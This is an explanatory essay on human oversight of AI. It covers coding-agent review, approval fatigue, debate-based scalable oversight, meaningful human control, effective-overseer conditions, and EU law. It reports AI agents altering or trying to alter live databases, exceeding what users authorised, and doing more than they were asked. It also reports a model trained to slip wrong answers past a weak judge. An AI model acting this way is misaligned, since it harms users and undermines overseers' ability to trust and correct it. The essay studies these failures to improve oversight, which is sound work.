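Mistakes usually take less work to fix if the developer reviews the agent's plan before it writes the code. Suppose the agent plans to count waiting time from a scan's arrival at the AI server, so a scan that never arrived would show no waiting time. The developer can fix this by correcting one line of the plan, but in the finished code the same mistake may affect several files.

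Some errors appear only while the agent is working. If a test fails because the database lacks a field, the agent may propose a command that adds it. Running the command is routine on a test copy, but on the live database it could take down the waiting list. The command may look nearly the same in both cases. Anthropic's internal incident log includes a case in which an agent tried to alter a live database in this way.

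### What developers do in practice

Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed their 17 developers in July and August 2025. Sixteen of them used agents several times a week, mostly at well-resourced technology firms. Their accounts fell into four kinds of oversight work:

- Control set beforehand: developers limited what the agent could do alone, for example by forbidding it to delete certain files, and maintained a file of standing instructions. Several still felt they had little control, and most relied on prompts more than on these instructions.
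- Planning together: they drafted a plan with the agent, split the task into small parts that they could test separately, and sometimes wrote the crucial piece of code themselves. They found it hard to know how much detail the agent needed.
- Real-time monitoring: they could follow the agent's log and stop it, but rarely did. One developer found that a misdirected agent did not recover when corrected, so it was better to stop it, rewrite the prompt and start again.
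- Later review: they read the changes, ran tests and asked for fixes. Unfamiliar code took longer to understand, and each fix could alter other parts, so they had to review everything again.

The division partly reflects the interview questions, which covered what people did before, during and after the agent's work. The developers also gave their agents fairly small tasks, which made it easy to skip monitoring. Someone whose agent works for several hours might need to watch it more.

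The developers used shortcuts to save time in later review. They treated the plan as a faithful account of what the agent had done, took passed tests as proof of correct code, skimmed summaries for anything odd, and trusted the agent on subjects they didn't know. One developer had released a feature written in a programming language they hadn't known a month earlier. Dhanorkar and colleagues consider these shortcuts necessary because developers had more material than they could review, but leave open which shortcuts are safe.

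*How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (Shen, Zhang and Wang, 2026) provides some evidence on the second shortcut. It uses a benchmark in which agents fix real software problems. Of 14,446 fixes that passed the benchmark's tests, 2,682 (18.6 percent) failed a stricter set. Some of the stricter tests demand more than the original problem did, so the share of fixes that are actually wrong is probably lower. Still, passing tests is far from proof that a fix is correct, and it is even weaker evidence when the agent wrote the tests, because the agent may have built the same misunderstanding into the fix and the tests. A developer who plans to read only the test results should at least check what the tests cover.

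### Approval fatigue

When an agent asks for permission repeatedly, people stop paying close attention to what they approve, which is called approval fatigue. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97 percent of Claude Code's permission prompts, but reject 39 percent of the plans it presents.

Like a low override rate, the 97 percent figure doesn't prove carelessness, because most commands are safe. But interviews with software practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) support carelessness as an explanation, since participants described clicking through familiar prompts and sometimes skipping review under time pressure.

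In a test by Anthropic, a research vendor hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6 percent) refused it. Auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands (89 percent). The testers refused six that auto mode would have let through, so requiring both to approve would have stopped 943.

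Testers refused about 17 percent of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts. Fatigue seems to contribute, but it explains only part of the failure, because even fresh testers missed about five out of six dangerous commands. Anthropic doesn't report how often testers refused safe commands. If they refused 3 percent of them, the rate at which users refuse prompts in general, their sensitivity (d′) would be about 0.8 and their criterion about 1.5, which would make them both poor at recognising danger and very reluctant to object.

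The study is limited because Anthropic sells the product and the testers had none of their own projects at risk in the test environment. In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, the programmer Willison (2026) accepts that constant approval doesn't keep people safe, but notes that the automated check still missed 11 percent and asks for more independent confirmation. In Anthropic's earlier evaluation, the check missed 17 percent of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what its user authorised.

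The content of the prompts probably matters as much as their number. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports of file mishaps involving agents and finds that problems with user review contributed to 105. In 80 of these, the user had let the agent act without asking, and in 31 the prompt was uninformative. A request to run a setup script, for instance, names the script but doesn't show what it will do. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) finds that current products show people the most useful information when they approve plans and file edits, while the far more common prompts for single commands often show only a line of code.

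Asking a person to approve an agent's actions more often can even reduce safety. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) compares a reviewer who gets five requests with one who gets hundreds and approves a malicious action among them. Similarly, deferring too many scans to a radiologist can add errors.

Many users respond by no longer requiring approvals. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that people with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run without any approvals in about 20 percent of sessions, and that this rises to over 40 percent by 750 sessions. Users also interrupt the agent more often as they gain experience, from about 5 percent of turns to about 9 percent. (A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it stops.) Anthropic takes this as a sign that experienced users monitor the agent and step in when needed, instead of approving each action.

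That is plausible, but users mostly interrupt to get the work done. In a sample of 500,000 interruptions, which Anthropic's own model classified, users stepped in 32 percent of the time to supply missing technical context or corrections, and 17 percent of the time because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. The figures don't measure how many harmful actions users stopped or missed.

The agent can also stop itself to ask for clarification. Claude Code did this more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. This is a form of deferral and has the same limit, because an agent that is confidently wrong has no reason to ask.

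### Remedies, and what they cost in speed

Besides the training and rotation described earlier, Mitchell and colleagues propose changes to the interface and to the overseer's job. Some of these changes deliberately add steps for the developer, who might have to record their own view before seeing the agent's recommendation, say what evidence would change their mind, or explicitly verify a consequential action before the agent continues.

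Other remedies reserve the reviewer's attention for decisions that need it. An agent could work freely within set bounds and present related changes together once it finishes a logical unit of work. Software could check anything that requires no judgement. In the waiting list example, the developer would review the new calculation, the display and the tests together instead of approving thirty separate edits.

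Mitchell and colleagues also propose measuring the oversight itself, by planting errors and by checking whether review times stay short as the work gets more complex. They acknowledge that this is workplace surveillance, that employers could use the data to judge performance, and that people may adjust their behaviour to suit the measure. They recommend that overseers not benefit from the output they approve. A user who oversees their own agent can't meet that condition, so a colleague would have to review at least the important changes.

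The obvious objection to frequent interruptions is that people use agents to save time. Anthropic reports that business customers who adopted auto mode submit about 25 percent more proposed code changes. Those customers may already have been more productive, and more changes don't necessarily mean more useful software, but frequent interruptions surely slow people down. Developers who find them unbearable can turn them off, which leaves less oversight than a less intrusive design would have.

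Human checks slow an agent much less when few actions require them. In Anthropic's sample of nearly a million actions by its customers' agents, only 0.8 percent appeared irreversible. At that rate, an agent that takes 500 actions would stop about four times if only irreversible actions needed verification. The estimate comes from an AI model's reading of each action, and some reversible actions also do serious harm. Even so, the delay is a weak objection to carefully checking the few irreversible actions, though it is a good reason not to require approval for every action. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems.

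### Scalable oversight

In the cases discussed so far, the developer could in principle have done the agent's work and checked all of it. Alignment researchers, who study how to make AI systems act as people intend, also plan for cases where this isn't possible. They call the problem of supervising systems more capable than their supervisors "scalable oversight". The supervisor may decide whether to accept a piece of work, or their judgement may serve as a reward signal for training the system.

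Most proposals give the overseer help from other AI systems. One system may criticise another's work, two may debate in front of the overseer, or the overseer may split a task into parts. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) cautions that splitting helps only if people can judge the parts more easily than the whole. In research, experts may still disagree about some parts, such as how much an experiment proves.

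Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, tested a method called proposer–critic debate, using weaker AI models as judges:

1. A strong model, the proposer, answers a problem.
2. A critic sees the problem and the answer, and decides whether it agrees.
3. Both argue for their positions over two rounds. Within a round, neither sees what the other is writing.
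4. The weaker judge reads the problem, the answer and the arguments, and rules the answer right or wrong.

For the waiting list, the critic might object that the code gives a negative waiting time for a scan taken just before midnight. The developer may not have thought of that case, but can test it in a minute. The method depends on errors being easier to confirm than to find.

Elasky and colleagues compared debate with a version that had no critic, using programming problems and visual logic puzzles with known answers. Debate improved the judge's verdicts in three of five pairings of models, mainly because the judge accepted fewer wrong answers. In those three, the critic was better than the judge at recognising wrong answers, and the judge checked the critic's claims. In the other two, the critic had no such advantage, and the judge often summarised the critic's objections without testing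 them. A single critique gave nearly all of the benefit of a multi-round debate. Five pairings are too few to establish a general rule.

Debate can also help during training. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model on mathematics problems using verdicts from a weaker AI judge. Without a critic, the model learned to get wrong answers past the judge, so its reward rose while its accuracy fell. With a critic rewarded for convincing the judge that the answer was wrong, accuracy peaked at 74.7 percent, compared with 72.6 percent without one, and stayed high for longer. Training on the true answers reached 77.3 percent. The researchers had to limit the length of the critic's responses, because in early trials it won almost every time by writing more.

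People may gain more from debate than weak AI judges do. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) asked non-experts to choose between a true and a false statement about a little-known scientific or technological development. About half of the participants started with a mistaken belief. Reading a debate between two AI models raised accuracy from 41.3 to 57.6 percent, while accuracy stayed at about 50 percent when participants talked to a single AI adviser assigned to argue for one of the two statements. When groups voted after a debate, with votes weighted by confidence, accuracy rose from 45.8 to 65.3 percent. Results for AI judges varied by model, and one small model's accuracy fell from 72.3 to 47.5 percent.

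Debate clearly helped these participants, but 57.6 percent is not much better than a coin toss, and a hospital couldn't release software on that basis. Code is easier to check because a reviewer can run it, but AI reviewers still miss many errors. Shen and colleagues had three Claude models review 90 fixes that had passed the benchmark's tests, 55 of which the researchers classed as wrong. Even in the best setting, the reviewers accepted 45 percent of the wrong fixes. They may have done better than this figure suggests, because for 32 of the 55, the original problem may not have required what the failed test checked. Two of the three researchers are affiliated with a company that makes a review tool.

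### When the helper makes the same mistakes

*The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) argues that an AI reviewer from the same model family as the coding agent shares its training and blind spots, so it is likely to miss the same errors. Without a separate specification, the reviewer also has nothing to check the code against. A developer in Dhanorkar and colleagues' study gave the same prompt to two different agents and felt safer when they agreed, but their agreement may be weak evidence if they share blind spots.

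Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for how often two models both accept a false claim:

shared errors = p₁p₂ + ρ × √[p₁(1 − p₁)] × √[p₂(1 − p₂)]

p₁ and p₂ are the shares of false claims that each model accepts, and ρ is the correlation between their errors. In the invented cases below, the agent accepts 20 percent of false claims. The correlations, 0.36 within model families and 0.26 across them, are averages that Gorbett and colleagues measured using the models' internal activity.

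| Helper | False claims the helper accepts | Correlation | False claims both accept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors unrelated to the agent's | 20% | 0 | 4.0% |
| Same family | 20% | 0.36 | 9.8% |
| Different family | 20% | 0.26 | 8.2% |
| Same family, more accurate | 10% | 0.36 | 6.3% |

Choosing a more accurate helper model reduces shared errors more than choosing one from another family. Across 15 models, pairing different families changed the rate of shared errors only slightly, from 9.8 to 8.9 percent with one way of reading the models and from 8.4 to 8.9 percent with another. The models judged fixed claims separately, and errors may be more strongly correlated when one model reviews another's work.

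The objection weakens the case for scalable oversight but doesn't refute it. In the experiment by Kenton and colleagues, the same model played both proposer and critic, and the critic still helped, probably because a model rewarded for looking for mistakes can find some it would otherwise miss. The developer can also add a check that comes from neither model, such as a list of real scans with waiting times worked out by hand.

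### Limits set in advance

Even with a critic's help, somebody has to judge each piece of work. In anticipatory oversight, people instead set and revise limits beforehand, so their workload doesn't grow with every action the agent takes. Baum and Laux therefore expect it to remain workable for fast agents.

For the waiting list, the developer could give the agent a copy of the database with invented patients and no access to the live one. The agent then couldn't stop the real list, even if the developer approved every command without reading it. Willison also favours running agents without access to data or tools that could cause harm.

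Such limits can't ensure that the waiting times are right, so the finished change still needs review. They also don't prevent all unwanted work. Participants in *Let the Agent Do It?* described agents that stayed within their permissions but did more than anyone had asked. Rules about single actions can also miss harm caused by a combination of actions.

Fatigue can also weaken limits set in advance. By June 2026, about half of the active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written rules that let it run certain commands without asking, and Anthropic found that many of these rules were broad enough to permit almost anything. Someone who writes such a rule to stop the prompts has set a limit that constrains very little. Baum and Laux's condition that people inspect the results and revise the limits therefore matters in practice. The developer could review the rules whenever the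 agent does something unexpected and remove any permission the task no longer needs.

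## What makes oversight morally meaningful

A developer who limits an AI agent's permissions may never see most of what the agent does. Engineers would judge this arrangement by how often something goes wrong. Philosophers and legal scholars also want to know whether the developer has the kind of control that makes someone answerable for the result, and whether the arrangement is fair to the people it affects.

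### From autonomous weapons to meaningful human control

Meaningful human control, the most widely discussed ethical standard for oversight, comes from the debate on autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human intervention. *Human-controllable AI* (Liu and Xu, 2025) traces the term to a 2013 report on British weapon systems by the campaigning organisation Article 36. By 2014 it was a central theme of United Nations talks on autonomous weapons. The idea has broad support but still no agreed definition, and it is not part of international humanitarian law.

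Critics of autonomous weapons feared that machines would fail to tell civilians from combatants, and that nobody would be responsible when they killed the wrong people. Some also held that no machine, however advanced, should control life and death. Armed forces commonly kept an operator "in the kill chain" to preserve human control. According to *Human–machine coordination in mixed traffic as a problem of Meaningful Human Control*, this requirement came to seem too loose, because operators have little time and incomplete information, and tend to accept what the system proposes.

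Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, give meaningful human control a philosophical basis. They start from John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's theory that people are responsible for an everyday action only if the process that leads to it responds to reasons and is their own. Someone whose phobia of open spaces keeps them from helping a person in the street fails the first requirement, and someone acting under brainwashing fails the second. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven treat an AI system as part of the process through which people act, and turn the two requirements into conditions called tracking and tracing.

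### Tracking

A system meets the tracking condition if it responds to the human moral reasons relevant in the circumstances and to the facts that bear on them. This means it would have behaved differently if those reasons or facts had been different. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe software that learned to tell wolves from huskies in photographs. Most of the wolves stood in snow, and the software had learned to recognise snow. It gave the right answers for the wrong reason, and would have called a husky in the snow a wolf.

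A CT tool could fail in the same way. Suppose a hospital sends its most serious cases to one scanner, and the tool has learned to recognise that scanner's images. The tool would do well in the hospital's own tests and badly elsewhere. To find the fault, the hospital would have to test the tool on scans without bleeds from that scanner and scans with bleeds from another one.

Radiologists' reason for putting one scan ahead of another is to see the patient in most danger first. A tool that sorts scans only by the probability of bleeding does not respond when an unflagged patient gets worse. But the "system" in this theory includes the people and organisation around the software, so the waiting list as a whole can still track the patients' danger if a nurse can phone the radiologist, who can then open the scan early. The same software would fail the condition at a hospital where nobody answers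 the phone at night.

Tracking doesn't guarantee that a system does good. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven consider a commander who knows that a weapon can't comply with the laws of war and uses it anyway to gain an advantage. The weapon is under meaningful human control, and the commander is culpable for the attack. Likewise, a hospital that knowingly accepted more missed bleeds to save staff time would be in control of its tool. Somebody also has to decide which reasons are relevant and whose they are, and people who accept the tracking condition can still disagree about those choices.

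### Tracing

The tracing condition requires at least one person who designs, deploys or uses the system to be able to understand its capabilities and possible effects. The same person must also be able to understand that others may legitimately blame them, or react morally in some other way, because of those effects.

The same person must have both kinds of understanding. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven imagine programmers who know a weapon's limits but leave responsibility for its use to commanders, who accept it but overestimate the weapon, so nobody satisfies the condition. With the CT tool, the vendor's engineers may know that it performs worse after brain surgery and assume that radiologists allow for this. The radiologists may accept responsibility for their reports without knowing about the weakness. The hospital could fix this by telling the radiologists, or by making a safety officer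 who knows the tool's limits explicitly responsible for how the hospital uses it.

A person can be responsible for an event because of something they did well before it. A drunk driver may be unable to control the car, but is responsible because of the earlier decision to drink. Van den Hoven argues that pilots should similarly check, before relying on an automated system, whether it will let them do what they ought to do in an emergency. Designers have a duty to make that check possible. A radiology department could check, before buying the tool, whether a radiologist can open scans out of order.

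Some critics of autonomous weapons insist that a person must decide on each attack shortly before it happens. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven disagree, although they doubt that commanders currently understand such weapons well enough to do without these decisions. On their account, "meaningful human control" can involve less direct involvement than the term suggests. A hospital could have it over reports that no radiologist reads, if the people who authorised the reports understood the tool, accepted responsibility and confined it to suitable scans.

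The tracing condition also seems too easy to satisfy in one respect. A single engineer at the vendor who understood the tool and accepted responsibility for it could satisfy the condition for every hospital that bought it. Patients would probably want someone nearer to them to understand the tool too.

### Turning the conditions into design requirements

Engineers have found meaningful human control hard to apply. *Principles and Framework for the Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control* (Calvert, 2025) reviews attempts in defence, driving and health care, and concludes that the concept still doesn't give enough explicit guidance for safety-critical systems.

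One approach is to change the surroundings instead of the machine. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven suggest separate lanes for self-driving cars that can't deal safely with cyclists. A hospital could similarly keep scans taken after brain surgery away from the CT tool.

Another approach is to write down the moral limits of a system's job. In *Meaningful human control*, Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues (2021) call these limits a moral operational design domain. Kozlovski (2025) explains in *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control* that they could forbid a self-driving car from crossing lawns except in emergencies, and stop it from judging its passenger's choice of destination.

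A third proposal, by Mecacci and Santoni de Sio, ranks reasons by how close they are to the action. The system follows a person's immediate wish unless it conflicts with a more distant reason, such as safety. In their example, a car lets its passenger Lucy take the wheel, then takes back control when she fails to slow down for an obstruction.

Kozlovski objects that the relevant reasons often don't determine what to do. The philosopher Joseph Raz gives the example of someone choosing between a career as a lawyer and one as a clarinettist. Neither career has to be better than the other, but it would be odd to call them exactly equal. In such a case, tracking the reasons correctly would not lead a system to one particular choice.

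The waiting list could present such a case if one patient has a probable small bleed and another has no flag but is slowly getting worse. Doctors might reasonably disagree about whom to see first. The software will still put one of them first, perhaps because of a detail in its scoring that nobody chose for that purpose. Despite this objection, the tracking condition is still useful because it rules out orders that are clearly wrong, such as leaving a patient with a large bleed until morning. For the open cases, the hospital could adopt its own policy or have the software show both scans to a radiologist.

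### Four conditions for an effective overseer

Meaningful human control is a property of a whole system. Sterz and colleagues instead give four conditions for an individual overseer to be effective.

| Condition | What the overseer needs | How a radiologist could lack it |
|---|---|---|
| Causal power | The power to make a relevant difference to the system or its effects | The override button works, but the emergency department has already acted on the tool's draft |
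| Epistemic access | Sufficient knowledge of the situation, including the risk and how to reduce it | Nobody has mentioned that the tool often mistakes calcium for blood |
| Self-control | The ability to decide on any available course of action and follow through | After a long night shift, the radiologist can't keep their attention on the scans |
| Fitting intentions | The intention to reduce risks, with due regard for other people's interests | The radiologist wants to finish early and approves whatever the tool proposes |

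An option that only seems to make a difference, such as a broken stop button, gives an overseer no causal power. An overseer's intentions can also be unfitting without malice. Sterz and colleagues describe a manager who must invite the best candidates to interviews and also correct unfairness in the hiring tool. These duties conflict if correcting the unfairness means inviting candidates who look weaker.

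Sterz and colleagues conclude that an overseer is effective if and only if they are morally responsible and have fitting intentions. The argument runs as follows:

1. The main purpose of oversight is to reduce risk.
2. A person can reliably reduce a risk only if some available action would avert it, they know of the risk and the action, they are able to carry it out, and they want to.
3. An overseer is therefore effective if and only if they meet the four conditions.
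4. A person is morally responsible for something if and only if they have causal power, epistemic access and self-control with respect to it.
5. Putting "morally responsible" in place of those three conditions in step 3 gives the conclusion.

"Responsible" here means that the matter is up to the person, which doesn't imply that they did anything wrong. The last step is clearly valid, so any problem must be in step 3 or 4.

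Step 2 shows at most that the conditions are necessary, while step 3 adds that they are enough. That addition depends largely on the word "sufficient" in the definitions. If a well-meaning, alert radiologist keeps missing bleeds, one can always say their knowledge was insufficient. This makes the claim hard to refute, but a hospital might discover the lack of knowledge only through the missed bleeds. Sterz and colleagues defend the vagueness by arguing that different settings need different amounts of knowledge and power.

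Negligence is a problem for step 4. A radiologist who skipped the training on calcium deposits lacks epistemic access when one appears, so by this definition they are not responsible for the mistake, though most people would say they are. The definition can handle this much as tracing does, by locating the responsibility at the moment the radiologist chose to skip the training. But then an overseer can be to blame for an error despite being ineffective when it occurred, so the equivalence holds only if effectiveness and responsibility are assessed at the same moment.

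### An overseer with too many cases

AUSPUBLAW's *Reason Giving Without Reasoners* (2025) discusses a plan in Nevada to have an AI system draft rulings on contested unemployment benefits. A human referee would review each draft and sign or revise it. The aim was to cut the time for a ruling from three hours to five minutes.

At that pace, a referee could sign 96 rulings in an eight-hour day. Suppose that a proper check takes 20 minutes, and that the referee is alert, knows the law, wants to be fair and can change any draft. The referee could properly check any one of the 96 cases, but only 24 in a day. The other 72 claimants would get a signature from someone who hasn't examined their case.

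Sterz and colleagues could answer that this referee doesn't meet the conditions, because they list time pressure as a threat to epistemic access and, in extreme cases, to causal power. That answer is right, but it means an auditor has to apply the conditions to the whole caseload. An auditor who watched the referee handle one case without time pressure would wrongly conclude that the oversight was effective.

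Under this equivalence, if the referee lacks epistemic access to the 72 unread cases, they are not morally responsible for the errors in them, even though their name is on every ruling. They may still be responsible for choosing which 24 to read and, if they could have refused, for signing the rest. The people who set the pace had more power over the outcome than the referee did.

### A team in which nobody meets every condition

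Suppose the CT tool starts missing bleeds in one group of patients. A safety officer sees the pattern in the data but can't suspend the tool. The clinical lead can suspend it but doesn't monitor the data. The radiologists can correct individual reports but can't see the pattern. No one on the team has both the knowledge and the power needed to address this risk.

The definition by Sterz and colleagues covers responsibility that several people share when each of them meets the conditions. For simplicity, it leaves out the responsibility of a group as such, though they say one could adapt it. A team in which an officer warns the lead, who then suspends the tool, may work well, but the definition, taken literally, implies that this team contains no effective overseer.

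The warning arguably gives the lead epistemic access, so one person does meet all the conditions by the time it matters. Sterz and colleagues don't require perfect knowledge, and the lead need not be able to repeat the analysis. But effective oversight then seems to depend on the connection between the individuals as well as their abilities. If nobody reads the officer's reports, the same people with the same abilities are ineffective. A hospital that used the four conditions to assess a team would therefore need to add a requirement that the relevant knowledge reaches someone with the power to act, soon enough to prevent harm.

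### Reasons that don't depend on fewer errors

Sterz and colleagues choose risk reduction as the purpose of oversight and acknowledge that other purposes would lead to other definitions. Some arguments for human involvement would hold even if people caught no errors.

One source of oversight's moral meaning is respect for the person being judged. Solove and Matsumi argue in *AI, Algorithms, and Awful Humans* (2023) that deciding about people involves special emotional and moral considerations. Writers often express this idea in terms of dignity, but the word needs explaining before it can support a rule. Huq cites a survey in *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020) that found US Supreme Court justices using it in five different senses. A plausible version is that someone who may lose a home or their freedom deserves a decision from somebody who can understand what that loss means.

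A second reason is the chance to be heard. People feel a need to explain themselves, and on one view Huq discusses, losing the opportunity denies their self-worth even if speaking would have changed nothing. It matters that the listener could be moved by what they say, so a form that accepts comments nobody reads doesn't give them a hearing.

Mercy is different again, because a person may admit that a rule applies to them and still ask for an exception. *Better together?* (Corrêa, Garsia and Elbi, 2025) describes a teacher who finds out that a failing student has a learning disability or is caring for siblings, and offers more time or another kind of assessment. A grading system that applied the standard correctly would have failed the student, and an overseer would have had no error to catch, unless one says that the standard itself was wrong for this student.

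Another argument for human oversight appeals to democratic legitimacy. Some legal theorists hold that the law can claim citizens' allegiance only if they take part as equals in decisions about them. Juries are a related example, since they put members of the public between the state and the person it wants to punish. Huq does not accept that a legitimate state must involve people personally in its deliberations. A public decision on whether an agency should use an algorithm at all, as Green proposes, may also serve legitimacy better than having an official sign each output.

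Corrêa and colleagues find three claims in the literature that link human oversight to fairness. One is that people can correct an AI system's bias and errors. Support for this claim depends on the evidence about overseers' performance. Another is that a natural person can answer for a decision when an AI system can't. But naming someone to answer for a decision is fair only if they had the time, training and authority to influence it, and Corrêa and colleagues worry about burdening the appointed overseer, whom they call the weakest link in the chain.

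Their third claim is that people bring empathy and attention to circumstances. This conflicts to some extent with equal treatment. The teacher helps the student whose problems come to light, while a quieter student with the same problems fails. In the hiring and lending experiment by Gaudeul and colleagues, people's own preferences biased their choices, and such preferences may also influence whom they empathize with. Empathy also needs some contact with the person concerned. A benefits referee who speaks to a claimant has an opportunity for empathy that a radiologist looking at an anonymous scan mostly lacks.

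### A right to a human decision

These reasons have led some lawyers to propose a right to a human decision, and European data protection law already contains a limited version. Huq describes how the authorities refused housing assistance to Catherine Taylor, an Arkansas woman, because an automated background check had wrongly flagged her. She got the mistake corrected only because one conscientious person looked into it.

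The case is troubling, but it supports a right to have a person review the decision and doesn't show that a person should have made it originally. Huq argues that people design and train every such system, so the proposed right is meaningful only if it requires human judgement after the machine has classified a particular individual.

Huq examines four possible grounds for the right, mainly where the state grants benefits or uses coercion, and finds that none supports it in general:

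- Accuracy: where both people and machines can do a task, machines often make fewer errors. If the errors fall unfairly on one group, going back to people may produce the same unfairness with more errors.
- Participation and giving reasons: the law already lets lawyers speak for defendants, which suggests that it protects the choice of a representative more than personal involvement.
- The quality of the decision: a machine may give no proper reasons or fail to consider the individual, but Huq finds no general right to a human in this either.
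- Wider effects on society, such as shifts in social power: these too fail to justify a general right.

The objection about lawyers seems incomplete. It shows that people needn't speak for themselves, but it doesn't settle whether a human has to listen, because a defendant who speaks through a lawyer is still addressing a judge or jury who can respond to the argument.

Huq also gives an example of how a preference for human judgement can lead to worse results. The city of Flint, Michigan, had a highly effective machine-learning tool for finding defective water pipes. In 2018, under pressure from residents, the city stopped using it and went back to human judgement, which found defective pipes at a far lower rate. Deciding which pipes to dig up does not involve judging a person, so respect and mercy are not relevant to that decision.

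Huq would replace the right to a human decision with a right to a well-calibrated machine decision, which would also protect privacy, equality and due process. The Regulatory Review's *A Right to a Better Decision* interprets this as a right to better decisions, whether from people or machines, and suggests that the public may one day demand AI decisions. But Huq says machines should not make decisions that call for ethical or morally charged judgement. Deciding whether to show mercy calls for such judgement, so the proposal leaves more room for people than Huq's rejection of a general right suggests.

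Other researchers have also looked for a replacement for the right to a human decision. Adam-Prassl (2026), in *The Right to a Human Decision*, concludes that the right has neither ensured accuracy nor protected dignity, and proposes involving people before, after and above the loop. Kaminski and Urban (2021), in *The Right to Contest AI*, argue for an individual right to challenge AI decisions, modelled on due process. Shany (2023) instead compares the arguments for the right to a human decision with how advocates have justified new human rights in the past: through moral claims, an analysis of the problem and broad political support. A right to contest would have helped Catherine Taylor directly if she had known about the flag and could have reached someone with the power to remove it.

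### The person on the other side of the decision

The tests so far all concern the overseer's power, knowledge and workload. Ji (2026), in *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions*, criticises the oversight literature for this focus on the professional who uses the system. In Ji's view, the central question is whether the person subject to a judgement keeps enough room to understand, question and reshape it.

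Ji takes the word "opting" from the philosopher Edna Ullmann-Margalit, who used it for decisions that change a person's life, can't be undone and rule out other lives they could have led. The illusion arises when an AI system appears to offer a meaningful choice of this kind while weakening the person's ability to make one. For example, a student may choose computer science because AI seems to make the degree valuable, while AI is automating the junior jobs that the degree used to lead to.

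In Ji's view, even a right to recourse may come too late. Research on recourse examines what people would have to change to get a different result, such as a loan or a job offer, but it takes that result as given and doesn't examine how it became the goal. Ji proposes that systems should disclose the limits of their predictions, fit their guidance to people's actual circumstances, and acknowledge and repair the loss when a path they recommended fails. The last demand is attractive but hard to meet, since nobody can say with much confidence how a person's life would have gone on a different path.

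Ji's account suits decisions about careers better than it suits a scan for bleeding, where the patient may be unconscious and wants the same thing as the doctor. Its criticism of oversight applies to the hiring tool. The applicant with the crackling recording has the most reason to check the transcript and knows best what she said, but the manager gets warnings and the technician gets statistics while she gets nothing. If the employer let applicants read and correct their transcripts, she could protect herself, and the manager would have fewer errors to find.

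Patients could also have a say in how the CT tool is used, though mostly before or after a scan. A hospital could include them on the committee that sets the alarm threshold, which balances missed bleeds against delays for everyone else. The hospital could also tell patients when the tool missed something, and review their scans on request.

### If the AI is more accurate alone

Pooled experiments suggest that adding a person tends to lower performance when the AI is better at the task than the person. Suppose an AI system makes 20 errors in 1,000 cases on its own, and 30 when an overseer reviews every case. If the errors are equally serious, someone who values oversight only for reducing harm should end the review of individual cases. Anyone who wants to keep it has to explain what benefit justifies ten more errors and who receives it, because the people harmed by those errors may not be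 the ones who benefit from having a person hear their case.

If good evidence showed that radiologists made the CT tool's reports worse, a hospital would probably have little moral reason to keep them checking every scan. A radiologist reading a scan isn't judging the patient and rarely hears from them, and a missed bleed can kill. The hospital would still need people who understand the tool, answer for it and can suspend it, and having them could satisfy both tracking and tracing.

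The chance to be heard and to ask for mercy matters more in benefits, sentencing and school discipline. "More accurate" may not be well defined when part of the decision is whether to make an exception. But a person kept for these reasons doesn't have to review every case. If the AI decided all 1,000 cases and 50 people asked for a hearing, an overseer who added errors at the same rate as before would cause about half an extra error on average, instead of the ten from reviewing every case. The number might be lower, since people with wrong decisions have more reason to ask for a hearing.

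This arrangement is weak because people have to ask. Those who don't understand the decision, can't take a day off work or have learned not to expect much from officials are less likely to ask. An agency that relied on requests would need to explain its decisions plainly, make asking easy, and check a sample of the cases where nobody asked.

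## What the law requires of providers, deployers and overseers

Since 2018, Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has restricted arrangements in which an agency lets an AI system decide every case and hears from people only if they ask. The EU's AI Act adds duties to design oversight into high-risk systems and to staff it properly, but these will not apply before December 2027.

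### When a decision is "solely" automated

Article 22 gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Refusing someone a loan or a benefit can have such an effect. An organisation may still fully automate the decision if this is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it, or if the person explicitly consents. If it relies on a contract or consent, it must at least let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. The conditions are stricter for decisions based on health data, which generally require explicit consent or a law that serves a substantial public interest.

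If a person takes a real part in the decision, it is not "solely" automated, and Article 22 doesn't apply. In joint guidelines in 2018, the EU's data protection authorities said that an organisation can't avoid the rule just by having an employee click "approve". The person must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and must consider all the relevant data. Routinely applying the system's output without influencing the result does not count as taking a real part.

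The Court of Justice of the EU went further in its December 2023 judgment in SCHUFA (case C-634/21). SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculates how likely people are to repay their debts. After a lender refused someone a loan, that person asked SCHUFA for information about the score. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied the score and its customers made the decisions. The Court held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to make, carry out or end a contract. Otherwise the person would have had little protection, because the lender couldn't explain the score and Article 22 wouldn't have applied to SCHUFA, which could explain it.

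The Court did not set a percentage for "strongly". The German court that referred the case had found that a low score led to refusal almost every time. How often people follow a system is relevant evidence, but it has the same weakness as an override rate. In its 2025 paper on automated decisions, the EDPS cites an audit that found Spanish police followed the recommendations of VioGén, a tool that assesses the risk of domestic violence, in 95 percent of cases.

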